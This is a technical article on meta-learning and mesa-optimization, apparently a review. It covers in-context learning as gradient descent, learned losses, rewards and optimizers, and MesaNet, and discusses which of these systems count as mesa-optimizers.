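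Hagiwara reports that a trained network used this method. Training used the least-squares answer itself as the target and penalized large weights, which favors sparse solutions. In the related *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), the match with the method was incomplete, and the network from one training run may not have used the division. With only two layers, the networks could also perform very few gradient steps, so these experiments don't show which method a deeper network would learn.

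There may be no simple algorithm that describes how a trained transformer behaves on sufficiently unusual inputs. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes attacks that alter the context to force a wrong prediction. Transformers and exact least squares disagreed on these inputs, and attacks designed against the transformers transferred poorly to least squares. Attacks also transfer poorly between transformers trained from different random seeds, according to a summary in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026).

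### Do pretrained language models work this way?

The Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raises three questions about how the theory would apply to GPT: which model GPT trains in its activations, how it gets a loss from a prompt in ordinary language, and whether it does so for every prompt. These questions don't arise in the regression experiments because their data come with a natural linear model and loss.

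In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it one to eight labeled examples in the prompt and compared its answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on the same examples by gradient descent. The two differed in accuracy and in the words they rated most likely. After fine-tuning on eight labeled news articles, the model classified 42% of new articles correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. With few examples, learning from the prompt was usually more accurate than fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may partly recognize a familiar task instead of learning it from scratch.

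They also changed the order of the examples, which does not affect a gradient step on the average loss. LLaMA's answers changed, and by much more than with gradient steps on one example at a time. This is good evidence against an exact match with gradient descent, though a network that only approximates it could still be affected by position.

Another objection is that the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker because only the product of the two matrices has to match, and many pairs of dense matrices have the same sparse product.

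The comparison with fine-tuning is also limited because the regression experiments suggest gradient steps on a small model held in the activations, while fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Shen and colleagues tried updating only the value matrix of one middle or late layer and still found a gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, but they could not search every possible part of the network. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the comparison to respect the order of a transformer's layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, information from later layers affects the updates to earlier ones, which can't happen as a model reads a prompt. A version of gradient descent that blocks this flow of information was significantly more similar to in-context learning.

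In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show more generally that, for any prompt, adding context to a transformer has exactly the same effect on its output as removing the context and making a particular small change to the weights after the attention layer. The two computations are mathematically equivalent, but the model's weights don't actually change. As the model processes more of the prompt, the equivalent weight changes form a sequence that looks like gradient descent.

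That resemblance alone is weak evidence of an optimizer, because the result holds even for random weights. As Dherin and colleagues point out, any sequence of additive updates $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ is gradient descent with step size $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\tfrac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W).$$

For example, when the count-and-sum network moves its guess $w$ from 2 to 2.5, one can call this a gradient step of size 1 on the loss $-0.5w$. But that loss keeps falling as $w$ rises, so it doesn't describe the task of estimating the hidden number.

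For linear attention with suitable weights, Dherin and colleagues recover one step of gradient descent on ordinary squared error. For softmax attention, they compare the equivalent weight changes with fine-tuning. The two follow similar paths, but these experiments also use linear functions, not natural language.

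## What happens when only part of the inner loop is learned?

An inner loop can combine hand-written parts with learned ones, and the combination determines where its objective is located. With a learned loss or a learned reward, the system optimizes a quantity that nobody wrote down. With a learned optimizer, a person specifies the loss, but a trained network determines how the weights change. A fourth design builds a regression solver into a network's layers, and training supplies the data that the solver fits.

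In a fully trained network, researchers have to infer from the activations whether there is an inner objective. With these mixed designs, they know where to look, although what they find may still be hard to interpret. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, describes a trade-off in how much structure to write by hand. Hand-written structure lets a method build on what people already know about learning algorithms. A method with less of it can discover a wider range of algorithms, but depends more on its training data.

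### Learned losses

In the hidden-number task, gradient descent on the squared distance to the readings settles at 4, while the best estimate is 3.5. Suppose the outer loop can add a term to that loss and train the two numbers $m$ and $\lambda$ in it:

$$L(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(\phi - m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi - x_i)^2.$$

This loss is smallest at $(\lambda m + \sum x_i)/(\lambda + n)$, so the best values for the outer loop to learn are $m = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. Gradient descent can then run until it converges and still end at $14/4 = 3.5$. With ten readings that average 4, it ends at $42/11 \approx 3.82$, again the best estimate. The update rule is the same as before, but the loss now contains what the outer loop learned about the family of tasks.

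Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, did this for reinforcement learning with a whole network as the loss. Their method, EPG, trains it as follows:

1. The outer loop makes 64 slightly altered versions of the loss network and gives each one to four parallel workers.
2. Each worker draws a task, starts a policy with random weights and trains it by gradient descent on its version of the loss. This can take tens of thousands of time steps.
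3. The worker then measures how much reward the trained policy earns.
4. The outer loop moves the parameters of the loss towards the alterations that produced better policies.

This procedure, called evolution strategies, doesn't require differentiating through the long inner loop. A policy would learn nothing useful from a random loss, so the researchers mixed in an ordinary policy-gradient loss at the start and phased it out over the first 500 of 5,000 rounds.

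The loss network receives the agent's recent situations, actions and action probabilities. In several experiments with simulated robots, it received no reward. The robots had to hop, walk or reach for a target, and their body proportions, physics or target positions varied between tasks. EPG's agents learned faster and collected more reward than agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that uses the reward. The reward influenced EPG's agents only through the outer loop, which had used it to score earlier agents. The learned loss's gradients correlated with PPO's at about 0.5, so the two methods moved the policies in related but clearly different directions.

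A learned loss can also encode a strategy for exploring. In one task, where the loss did receive the reward as an input, a robot had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. It built up speed in one direction until the reward showed whether that direction was right. If it was wrong, the loss produced a sudden large gradient that turned the robot around.

Houthooft and colleagues compared EPG with MAML and RL² on a four-legged robot that had trained only with targets to its right. On new targets to the right, all three methods reached about the same final performance, and RL² reached it fastest. With targets to the left, the RL² agent walked the wrong way, though more slowly than usual. The MAML agent also went the wrong way after one gradient step. It improved over ten steps but learned much more slowly than the EPG agent, which soon reached the new targets. The EPG agent had started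 from random weights, so it had no learned tendency to walk right. The comparison covers a single family of tasks, and the researchers call the generalization rudimentary.

The loss also failed in a way that hand-written losses usually don't. On the hopping robot, performance declined and then collapsed when training continued past the length used in the outer loop. The hidden-number task shows how this can happen. Suppose the outer loop scores the guess after one step of size 1 from a start of 2. Then the loss

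$$L(\phi) = -0.75\,(\bar{x} - 2)\,\phi$$

does as well as any other. If the readings average 4, the step moves the guess to 3.5. But the gradient never changes, so a second step moves it to 5 and a tenth to 17. An outer loop that scores the result after a fixed amount of training has no reason to prefer a loss with its minimum in the right place. Houthooft and colleagues largely fixed the problem by starting some inner loops from policies that earlier rounds had already trained, so that the loss also had to work later in learning.

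### Rules that learn what to predict

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms train a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The agent uses these estimates to judge its actions before all the rewards have arrived. EPG's learned loss has no hand-written value function, but many other learned rules keep one. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training could also find a replacement for the value function.

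In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs its action probabilities and an extra list $y$ of 30 numbers that nobody has given a meaning. A recurrent network reads the agent's experience backwards in time and produces two targets, $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$. The agent's weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \text{average of } \Big[\hat{\pi}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)\Big].$$

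A positive $\hat{\pi}$ makes action $a$ more probable in situation $s$, and a negative one less probable. The other term moves the list $y$ towards its target $\hat{y}$, using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The recurrent network receives the rewards and the agent's lists for the current and next situations, but not the situations themselves. The same rule therefore works in environments with quite different observations and actions.

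A person wrote this formula, but the learned targets determine much of what the agent learns. In the hidden-number task, a rule of this kind could compute $(2+s)/(1+n)$ from the sum $s$ and count $n$ of the readings and output the result, 3.5, as its target. Gradient descent would then only move the guess to 3.5. The agent also doesn't lower one fixed loss throughout training, because the targets change as it learns.

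The list $y$ came to hold the information that a value function would. Oh and colleagues fitted a small model that recovered the true values from $y$ almost as well as from a standard value function. The model could also recover values for agents that discount distant rewards more heavily, which a single stored value can't provide. A version of LPG with a hand-written value function did much worse than full LPG, so learning what to predict was important.

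Standard methods for learning values provably converge when the agent can store a separate value for every situation. LPG has no such guarantee because the outer loop trained it only to improve the agent's reward. Its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge, but in tests on 128 small grid worlds, predictions from different random starts converged to almost the same values.

LPG trained only on grid worlds and short chains of choices with delayed rewards. It beat A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, on most of these. It also reached superhuman scores on 14 Atari video games, although A2C did better on Atari overall. Training on more kinds of environment improved transfer to Atari, and the chains with delayed rewards helped especially.

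Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version of this idea in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper. In DiscoRL, a meta-network defines the loss for both the agent's policy and its predictions, some of which have no preset meaning. Many agents train with the same meta-network, each in its own environment, and the outer loop differentiates through their updates.

The group trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the training set produced a second rule, Disco103. The group tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods. More varied and complex training environments produced better rules. The learned predictions captured upcoming events such as large rewards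 and changes in how random the agent's choices would be.

An outside test had more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the released Disco103 rule to train small networks on six games for 4 million steps each. It also trained a new rule from scratch on sixteen games with randomly generated dynamics and rewards. The table gives average scores over five agents, with DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm, for comparison. Higher scores are better, including when they are negative.

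| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of six games, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. This result suggests that the rule's advantage may not carry over to small networks with little training. It doesn't contradict the results in *Nature*, which came from large image-processing networks that trained for 200 million steps on each game.

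Gaspard's own rule did better than its untrained version in all six games, so even random games can teach a rule something general. But the rule was unreliable in Space Invaders, where three agents scored between 271 and 284 while two scored 19 and 34, worse than agents with the untrained rule. The project used about 616 GPU-hours. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores, though the two kinds of hardware aren't directly comparable.

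### Learned rewards

A designer can also leave the whole reinforcement-learning algorithm as it is and train only the reward. Normally one reward serves two purposes, since the designer judges the agent by it and the agent also learns from it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with what they call the optimal reward framework. In slightly simplified notation, the best reward for the agent is

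$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{environments}}\big[F(\text{life of an agent that learns from } r)\big],$$

where $F$ is the designer's measure of success. They take an evolutionary view, in which $F$ is reproductive success and $r$ is what an animal finds rewarding. Here $F$ is the outer objective and $r$ defines the inner one.

Real agents plan only so far ahead and learn from limited experience. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-chosen internal reward $r$, different from what $F$ measures, can make up for these limits. An agent that could always find the best behavior would do no better with such a reward than with one that matches $F$.

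In a made-up example, an agent has 30 moves. At home, it can use a move to eat a snack worth 1 point. A field two steps away has a meal worth 10 points, and eating it puts the agent back at home, so each trip takes three moves. Ten trips would earn 100 points, while 30 snacks would earn only 30.

Suppose the agent always picks the move with the highest immediate reward. If it learns from the designer's points alone, it compares 1 for a snack with 0 for a step and never leaves home. If it also gets an internal reward of 2 for each step towards the field, it sets off at once and makes ten trips. The designer doesn't count the internal reward, but the agent's score in the designer's points still rises from 30 to 100.

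An agent that could plan three moves ahead would make the trips anyway, so the bonus would add nothing. The best internal reward therefore depends on the agent's limits as well as the designer's goal. The difference between the inner and outer objectives is deliberate here, and it improves the system's performance.

Later methods train the reward automatically. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusts the reward by gradient ascent while the agent is acting, using knowledge of how the agent works. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applies a similar idea to A2C agents that play Atari games. A network produces an extra reward, and the policy learns from the sum of this reward and the change in the game score. The outer loop trains the reward network to raise only the game score.

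A learned reward determines less of the inner loop than a learned loss does. The agent still runs a familiar algorithm to maximize total reward over time, and only the reward itself is new. EPG's loss, by contrast, can also control how strongly the policy changes at each point in learning.

### Learned optimizers

With a learned optimizer, a person specifies the loss, ordinary software computes its gradient, and a trained network turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Meta-SGD is a very simple example that multiplies each gradient entry by a trained step size. Kirsch points out that the gradient already contains the main signal for learning, which may limit the kinds of algorithm the outer loop can discover.

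The stated loss doesn't fully determine what the system does. In the hidden-number task, the gradient of the squared distance to the readings is $-2$ at the starting guess of 2. If the outer loop scores the final guess against the hidden number, it could train an optimizer to move the guess to 3.5 and stop, even though the gradient there is still $-0.5$. If the outer loop scores the squared distance to the readings instead, the optimizer will learn to continue to 4.

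Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, looked inside optimizers of this kind. They trained recurrent networks on four small problems: random linear regressions, a standard two-variable test function with a curved valley, and two classification tasks with neural networks of up to 82,250 weights. Each optimizer handles every weight separately and receives only that weight's gradient. With $h$ for the optimizer's memory, $g$ for the gradient and $x$ for the weight, it computes

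$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top h_{k+1}.$$

The outer loop trains the function $F$ and the readout $w$ to lower the average loss over a whole run. On this measure, the learned optimizers beat three standard methods on all four problems, even though the researchers had tuned each method for each problem with 2,500 random settings. The average gives extra weight to the early part of a run, when the loss is high. On linear regression, one standard method kept lowering the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had the better average because it started faster.

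To find out how the optimizers worked, Maheswaranathan and colleagues located states in which the memory stays put when the gradient is zero. Near such a state, the recurrent network behaves almost like a linear system, and its memory splits into independent parts that follow

$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}.$$

This is momentum, a well-known technique that uses a fading sum of past gradients to keep the weights moving in a consistent direction. The factor $\beta_j$ determines how quickly the sum fades. In the optimizer for the curved valley, one of these parts dominated. In some other optimizers, the trained factor exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and these optimizers performed just like ordinary momentum.

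The learned optimizers also limited the effect of very large gradients, as human designers do with gradient clipping. The amount of clipping depended on how often large gradients occurred in the task. Some other mechanisms resembled learning-rate schedules, which change the step size during training, and others resembled methods for adapting the step size to the problem. In these small cases, the outer loop mostly produced techniques that people already used, or combinations of them, along with some new forms of step-size adaptation.

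Larger learned optimizers have had trouble with tasks unlike those in their training. VeLO, the strongest earlier one, used 4,000 months of processor time on specialized chips, but did not generalize to models with more than 600 million weights. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, got better results by learning less. Their outer loop trains only a small network that proposes an update for each weight. The remaining steps are hand-written:

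- A standard procedure adjusts the proposed update for each weight matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.
- The optimizer divides the update by its root-mean-square size. An update of $(3, 4)$ and one of $(30, 40)$ both become about $(0.85, 1.13)$, so the learned network controls the direction but not the length.
- The user chooses the step size, and may also shrink the weights slightly at each step.

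Celo, an earlier version of Celo2, also learned the step-size schedule and failed on large tasks. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, using 8-by-8-pixel images and runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than its training tasks, and was at least competitive with AdamW, the usual hand-designed optimizer. On a standard image benchmark with 50,000 training steps, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

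These results are partly due to the hand-written parts. On a smaller language model, Celo2's learned network was stable on its own, but adding the procedure for weight matrices improved its results, as did using Adam for the other weights. In most of these tests, the researchers also tried seven step sizes and reported the best, as they did for AdamW. Even so, a learned update direction can evidently carry over to far larger tasks when people still set the step size.

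It is harder to generalize about how learning more of the inner loop affects its behavior. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between methods. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) study agents that learn alongside a partner, and compare MAPPO, which is written entirely by hand, with OPEN, which uses the same loss with a learned optimizer, and Disco103, which has a learned objective.

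In one task, simulated robots had to move together through wind. The partner learned either from their shared experience or from a separate copy of the environment. Shared experience changed the final score by −0.04 for MAPPO, by +0.17 to +0.24 for OPEN and by +0.70 for Disco103. The systems with more learned parts thus depended more on a partner adapting to them. The comparison between OPEN and MAPPO has fewer confounds, because Disco103 also uses a different network and handles stored experience differently.

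The learned objective, Disco103, did better than MAPPO with unfamiliar partners in a cooperative cooking game, scoring 10.0 to MAPPO's 3.0. MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with, but did worse with unfamiliar ones because the pairs had settled on habits that made agents block strangers' paths. Luo and Li's results therefore don't support a general rule that more learning makes an inner loop less robust.

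### Solvers inside a network's layers

The remaining design puts a hand-written optimizer into the forward pass of a network. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, do this in a language model. Each layer turns the text so far into pairs of keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, and then finds the matrix $\Phi$ that best predicts the values from the keys:

$$\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \zeta_{ti}\,\|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{trace}(\Phi \Lambda \Phi^\top).$$

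The weights $\zeta_{ti}$ let the layer gradually forget older pairs, and $\Lambda$ controls a penalty on large matrices. The layer's output for a query $q_t$ is $\Phi_t q_t$. It doesn't have to store every pair, because two running sums contain all it needs:

$$G_t = \gamma_t G_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad H_t = \gamma_t H_{t-1} + k_t k_t^\top, \qquad \Phi_t q_t = G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t.$$

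Here $\gamma_t$ is a trained gate between 0 and 1 that controls forgetting. (The full layer has another gate that controls how strongly each new pair counts.)

In the hidden-number task, $G$ is a running sum and $H$ is a count. Suppose every key and query is 1, each value is the reading minus 2, and $\Lambda = 1$ with no forgetting. Readings of 3, 4 and 5 give $G = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ and $H = 3$, so the output is $6/(3+1) = 1.5$. Adding back the 2 gives 3.5. The small recurrent network that solved this task earlier kept the same two quantities, but this layer explicitly solves a regression problem to get the answer.

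Several other modern layers fit a similar matrix with less computation. Von Oswald and colleagues describe them as taking one gradient step on the latest pair alone. The next table shows the effect on the hidden-number task when every reading is exactly 4. It uses the step sizes that give the best answer for three readings, 0.25 for linear attention and 0.37 for DeltaNet.

| Layer | Inner loss | How the layer lowers it | 3 readings | 10 readings |
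|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v_t^\top \Phi k_t$ | One gradient step | 3.50 | 7.00 |
| DeltaNet | $\tfrac12\Vert v_t - \Phi k_t\Vert^2$ | One gradient step | 3.50 | 3.98 |
| Mesa layer | Squared error on all pairs so far, plus a penalty | Solves it fully | 3.50 | 3.82 |

Only the Mesa layer gives the best estimate in both cases. Linear attention overshoots because its loss has no minimum and keeps falling as $\Phi$ grows. DeltaNet approaches the readings too closely because it has no penalty to hold it back. (Real versions of these layers have trained gates that can vary the step size, so they may do better than this.)

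Test-time training layers extend the same approach. Some take gradient steps on small batches of pairs or fit a small neural network instead of a matrix. A design called Titans adds momentum. In all of them, a person chooses the form of the loss and the method for lowering it.

MesaNet uses conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method for solving linear equations. The layer can stop when the remaining error is small enough, so the number of steps can vary between inputs. With no steps, it reduces to gated linear attention, and with $k$ steps it needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic. The speed tests on a model with a billion weights used 15 or 30 steps.

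The extra computation improved language modeling. At three sizes, up to a billion weights, MesaNet predicted held-out text better than DeltaNet and other recurrent designs. The recurrent designs, including MesaNet, did relatively well on words near the start of a text, while transformers did better on later ones. MesaNet beat the other recurrent designs on tasks that require information from the whole context, but transformers remained better at recalling specific details from it.

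The regression formula is hand-written, but its keys and values come from trained matrices, so the formula alone doesn't show what a layer predicts. In a language model, the keys and values may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. In the hidden-number example, "the reading minus 2" is easy to understand only because a person chose it. A designer could make the inner objective easier to understand by using the error in predicting the next word of the text so far, which would give the inner loss the same form as the loss that trains the whole model.

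### The four designs side by side

| Design | State that adapts | Update rule | Inner objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned losses and rules (EPG, LPG, DiscoRL) | The agent's weights | Hand-written gradient step | Learned, as a loss in EPG and as changing targets in LPG and DiscoRL |
| Learned rewards | The agent's policy or plan | Hand-written reinforcement-learning or planning algorithm | Total reward over time, with a learned reward |
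| Learned optimizers (Celo2) | The weights of the network in training and the optimizer's memory | Learned, with hand-written scaling and step size in Celo2 | Hand-written loss, which the learned rule may not fully minimize |
| Solvers inside layers (MesaNet) | Running sums in the network's activations | Hand-written solver with trained gates | Hand-written regression loss on learned keys and values |

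## Which of these systems count as mesa-optimizers?

Whether a system counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on which parts of the inner loop have to be learned and on what counts as search. MAML's inner loop isn't a mesa-optimizer on any common reading of the term, because a person wrote both its update rule and its loss. Black-box learners such as RL² are the strongest candidates, but their behavior alone doesn't show that they perform search. Designs that combine hand-written and learned parts fall in between, and even the researchers who introduced the term disagree about where to draw the line.

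### "Inner loop" names two different levels

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two approaches to meta-learning. In the first, meta-optimization, the designer builds a system to improve another optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues grant that this produces a kind of learned optimizer, but not the kind their paper is about. In the second, the designer trains a network on varied tasks until it does its own learning. They put RL² and the work of Wang and colleagues in this group and describe it as the closest that any research had come, by 2019, to producing mesa-optimizers, but they don't say that it had produced one.

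In MAML, the inner gradient descent is a base optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on the support data. The outer loop is a meta-optimizer because it optimizes how well that descent works. In RL², the outer loop is the base optimizer and the network is the learned algorithm.

| | MAML | RL² |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | Meta-optimizer | Base optimizer |
| Inner loop | Base optimizer | Candidate mesa-optimizer |
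| Where a mesa-optimizer would be | Inside the adapted network | The trained network itself |

The two inner loops are therefore one level apart. A policy that MAML has adapted might compare possible plans before each action, which would make the policy a mesa-optimizer but not MAML's gradient steps.

One can also describe MAML without a meta-optimizer. Its outer loop trains a program that includes a gradient step, so one could call the outer loop the base optimizer and the whole program the learned algorithm. The inner gradient descent is then optimization that the designer hard-coded. Hubinger and colleagues mention a similar system, Universal Planning Networks, which plans using built-in gradient descent.

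### Does the search have to be learned, or only the objective?

Taken literally, Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't say where the search procedure must come from. Suppose a designer builds a tree search into an agent, and training supplies the scores for comparing outcomes. The trained agent is a learned algorithm that searches for options that score high on an objective it represents. TreeQN, which searches a tree of predicted situations, works roughly like this, and Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer by design.

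Elsewhere, though, the paper treats hard-coded optimization as a way to avoid mesa-optimizers, because a system with a strong built-in search benefits less from learning another. Yet Hubinger and colleagues later say that hard-coding might let the designer specify or train the "mesa-objective" directly, and by their definitions only a mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective.

When the paper appeared as a series of forum posts in 2019, a reader asked whether the optimization algorithm had to be learned for a system to count as a mesa-optimizer, or only the objective. The reader also asked whether anything applied to learned algorithms that didn't apply to hard-coded ones. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, answered the second question. He said that with a hard-coded search, the programmer has more access to the learned objective and can train it towards a chosen goal or restrict its form. With a learned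 search, it is hard to tell which of a large network's weights represent the objective. Mikulik added that hard-coding the search doesn't fully solve the problem, because the learned objective may still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't settle whether the term covers both. Another reply in the discussion, also from one of the paper's authors, was more direct and excluded systems with hard-coded optimization. That leaves two criteria:

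- **Strict:** training has to produce both the search and the objective.
- **Objective-only:** training has to produce the objective, but a person may write the search.

Learned losses such as EPG's pass only the second test, because training produces the loss but the gradient descent that lowers it is hand-written. Learned rewards pass it for the same reason. LPG and DiscoRL are less clear because their targets change, so the agent has no single fixed objective.

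Learned optimizers such as Celo2 have a learned procedure but a hand-written loss, so they fail both tests. Mikulik groups them with hard-coded optimization for this purpose, because the programmer can still see what the system is optimizing. In the paper's terms, training them is meta-optimization. Learned optimizers in the ordinary machine-learning sense are therefore usually not mesa-optimizers.

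MesaNet contains many small optimizers with partly learned objectives, but this doesn't make the whole network an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network. In MesaNet, each regression loss only determines a matrix inside one layer. The network's output depends on many such layers, and no single regression loss ranks the possible outputs.

### Learning from history isn't evidence of search

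People who call RL² a mesa-optimizer usually argue that it keeps improving at a task while its weights stay fixed. A widely read forum post described the results of Wang and colleagues as a learning algorithm emerging spontaneously, and some readers took the results as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the results follow from basic reinforcement-learning theory. When an agent can't observe everything that matters, the best policy has to depend on what it has seen so far. The payout rates in a bandit problem are hidden, so a good policy must use past rewards. Training tends to find good policies, so it isn't surprising that it found one that does this. Shah compares it to a network that plays the video game Pong and has to look at the ball before moving the paddle. Shah would call the trained policy a learning algorithm,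 but sees almost no evidence in its behavior that the weights encode a search.

Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, gave an example of a policy that adapts without searching. 90% of the time, it picks the option with the highest reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise it picks at random. Trained networks do better than this. The best come close to tracking the task's sufficient statistics, but updating a few statistics isn't a search either.

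In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, as in their two-step task, the weights could simply store a rule that works every time: "pull the eleventh arm, then pull the arm it identifies".

The forum poster replied that it was hard to see how RL²'s maze agent could find its target without doing something one could reasonably call searching. This uses the word in a different sense from the 2019 definition, which concerns a search through options inside the system. An agent that walks down corridors until it sees the target is searching the maze, but it might choose each turn by a fixed rule.

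Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, uses a weather example to show how prediction can gradually turn into learning. If rain always lasts two days, a trained predictor will forecast more rain after the first wet day, and few people would call that learning. If rain instead becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the predictor's forecasts of rain will improve with each wet day, even though its weights are fixed. If the pattern also changes over time, a good predictor has to adapt to many kinds of regularity, and it begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm.

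Demski leans towards thinking there is a real distinction between a general learning algorithm and a very good model of one kind of data, but finds the boundary fuzzy and doesn't know which side the reinforcement-learning examples fall on.

### When would training produce a search?

The conditions under which RL² trains give a better reason to suspect a search than its behavior does. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of how training might divide its effort. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training applies, measured in bits, and let $N$ be the number of different tasks. The learned algorithm does $x$ bits of its own optimization within each task, and training has to spend $f(x)$ bits to produce an algorithm that can do so. The rest goes into tuning fixed responses, spread across all the tasks. Each task therefore receives

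$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose each bit of internal search uses up 20 bits of training that could have tuned the network for individual tasks. With 10 tasks, each task loses 2 bits of tuning and gains 1 bit from the search, so the search isn't worth having. With 100 tasks, each task loses only 0.2 bits and still gains 1. More varied training therefore favors internal search. According to the paper, memory should also favor it, because a network can store intermediate results and continue working on them. Meta-learning with a recurrent network provides both varied tasks and memory.

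But the model assumes that every task needs a completely different policy. The hidden-number task breaks this assumption, because one short formula gives the best estimate for infinitely many hidden numbers. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play. A wide range of tasks favors internal search only when no compact rule covers them. AdA's simulated world, where the hidden rules vary a great deal, may therefore be a better place to look for search than a bandit problem.

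### Search and control

A system can also pursue a goal without searching. Demski distinguishes search, which looks through candidates and selects a good one, from control, which acts directly to steer a situation towards a goal. A thermostat is a controller because it turns on the heating when the room is too cold, without comparing possible futures. A trained network could work similarly, with many learned rules instead of one. Demski calls such a network a mesa-controller.

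Demski doubts that controllers are much less worrying just because they don't plan with a model of the world. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and arrive at behavior nobody anticipated, even if it doesn't look like a search. If RL² contains such an algorithm, it could be a capable controller that doesn't meet the 2019 definition. Learned optimizers also resemble controllers, since they receive a gradient, change the weights and respond to the next gradient.

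The distinction is hard to apply to gradient descent. Each step uses only the slope at the current point and doesn't compare alternatives, much as a thermostat uses only the current temperature. Since gradient descent is Hubinger and colleagues' standard example of a base optimizer, "search" in their definition must cover more than listing candidates and picking the best, as a planner does.

### Is it enough to minimize squared error?

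In transformers that learn regression from examples in their context, the weights of a single trained linear attention layer carry out a gradient step on squared error. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the process in deeper networks as mesa-optimization. One commenter in a forum discussion of the gradient-descent results defended the term on the grounds that gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and squared error is an objective, which makes the usage consistent with the 2019 paper.

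Another commenter objected that the layer doesn't explicitly represent an objective. Some programs can compute the gradient of any loss they are given, but the trained layer computes one fixed formula that happens to be the gradient of a particular loss. If computing such a formula counts as optimization, then every program is an optimizer, because one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does. On this view, an optimizer has to be retargetable, meaning that its search could work towards a different objective.

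The hidden-number task shows the difference. Suppose the readings are 3, 4 and 11, and the guess starts at 2. One gradient step on half the mean squared error, with a step size of 0.75, moves the guess to 5. If a MAML user replaces that loss with the mean absolute error, the software computes the new gradient, $-1$, and one step with the same step size moves the guess from 2 to 2.75. With many small steps, the guess would approach the median, 4, instead of the mean, 6.

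The attention layer has no part that holds the loss, so nobody can make this replacement. It multiplies each reading's distance from 2 by a fixed number and adds up the results. The gradient of the absolute error depends only on whether a reading is above or below the guess, so the layer would need a different kind of computation to follow that gradient.

Retargetability also has unclear limits. A commenter who defended the original usage asked whether a network would qualify if its prompt could switch it between three losses, or if no prompt could but changing one internal parameter could. The commenter also asked how much of a circuit one can change before it becomes a different circuit. They suspected that there may be no clear cutoff.

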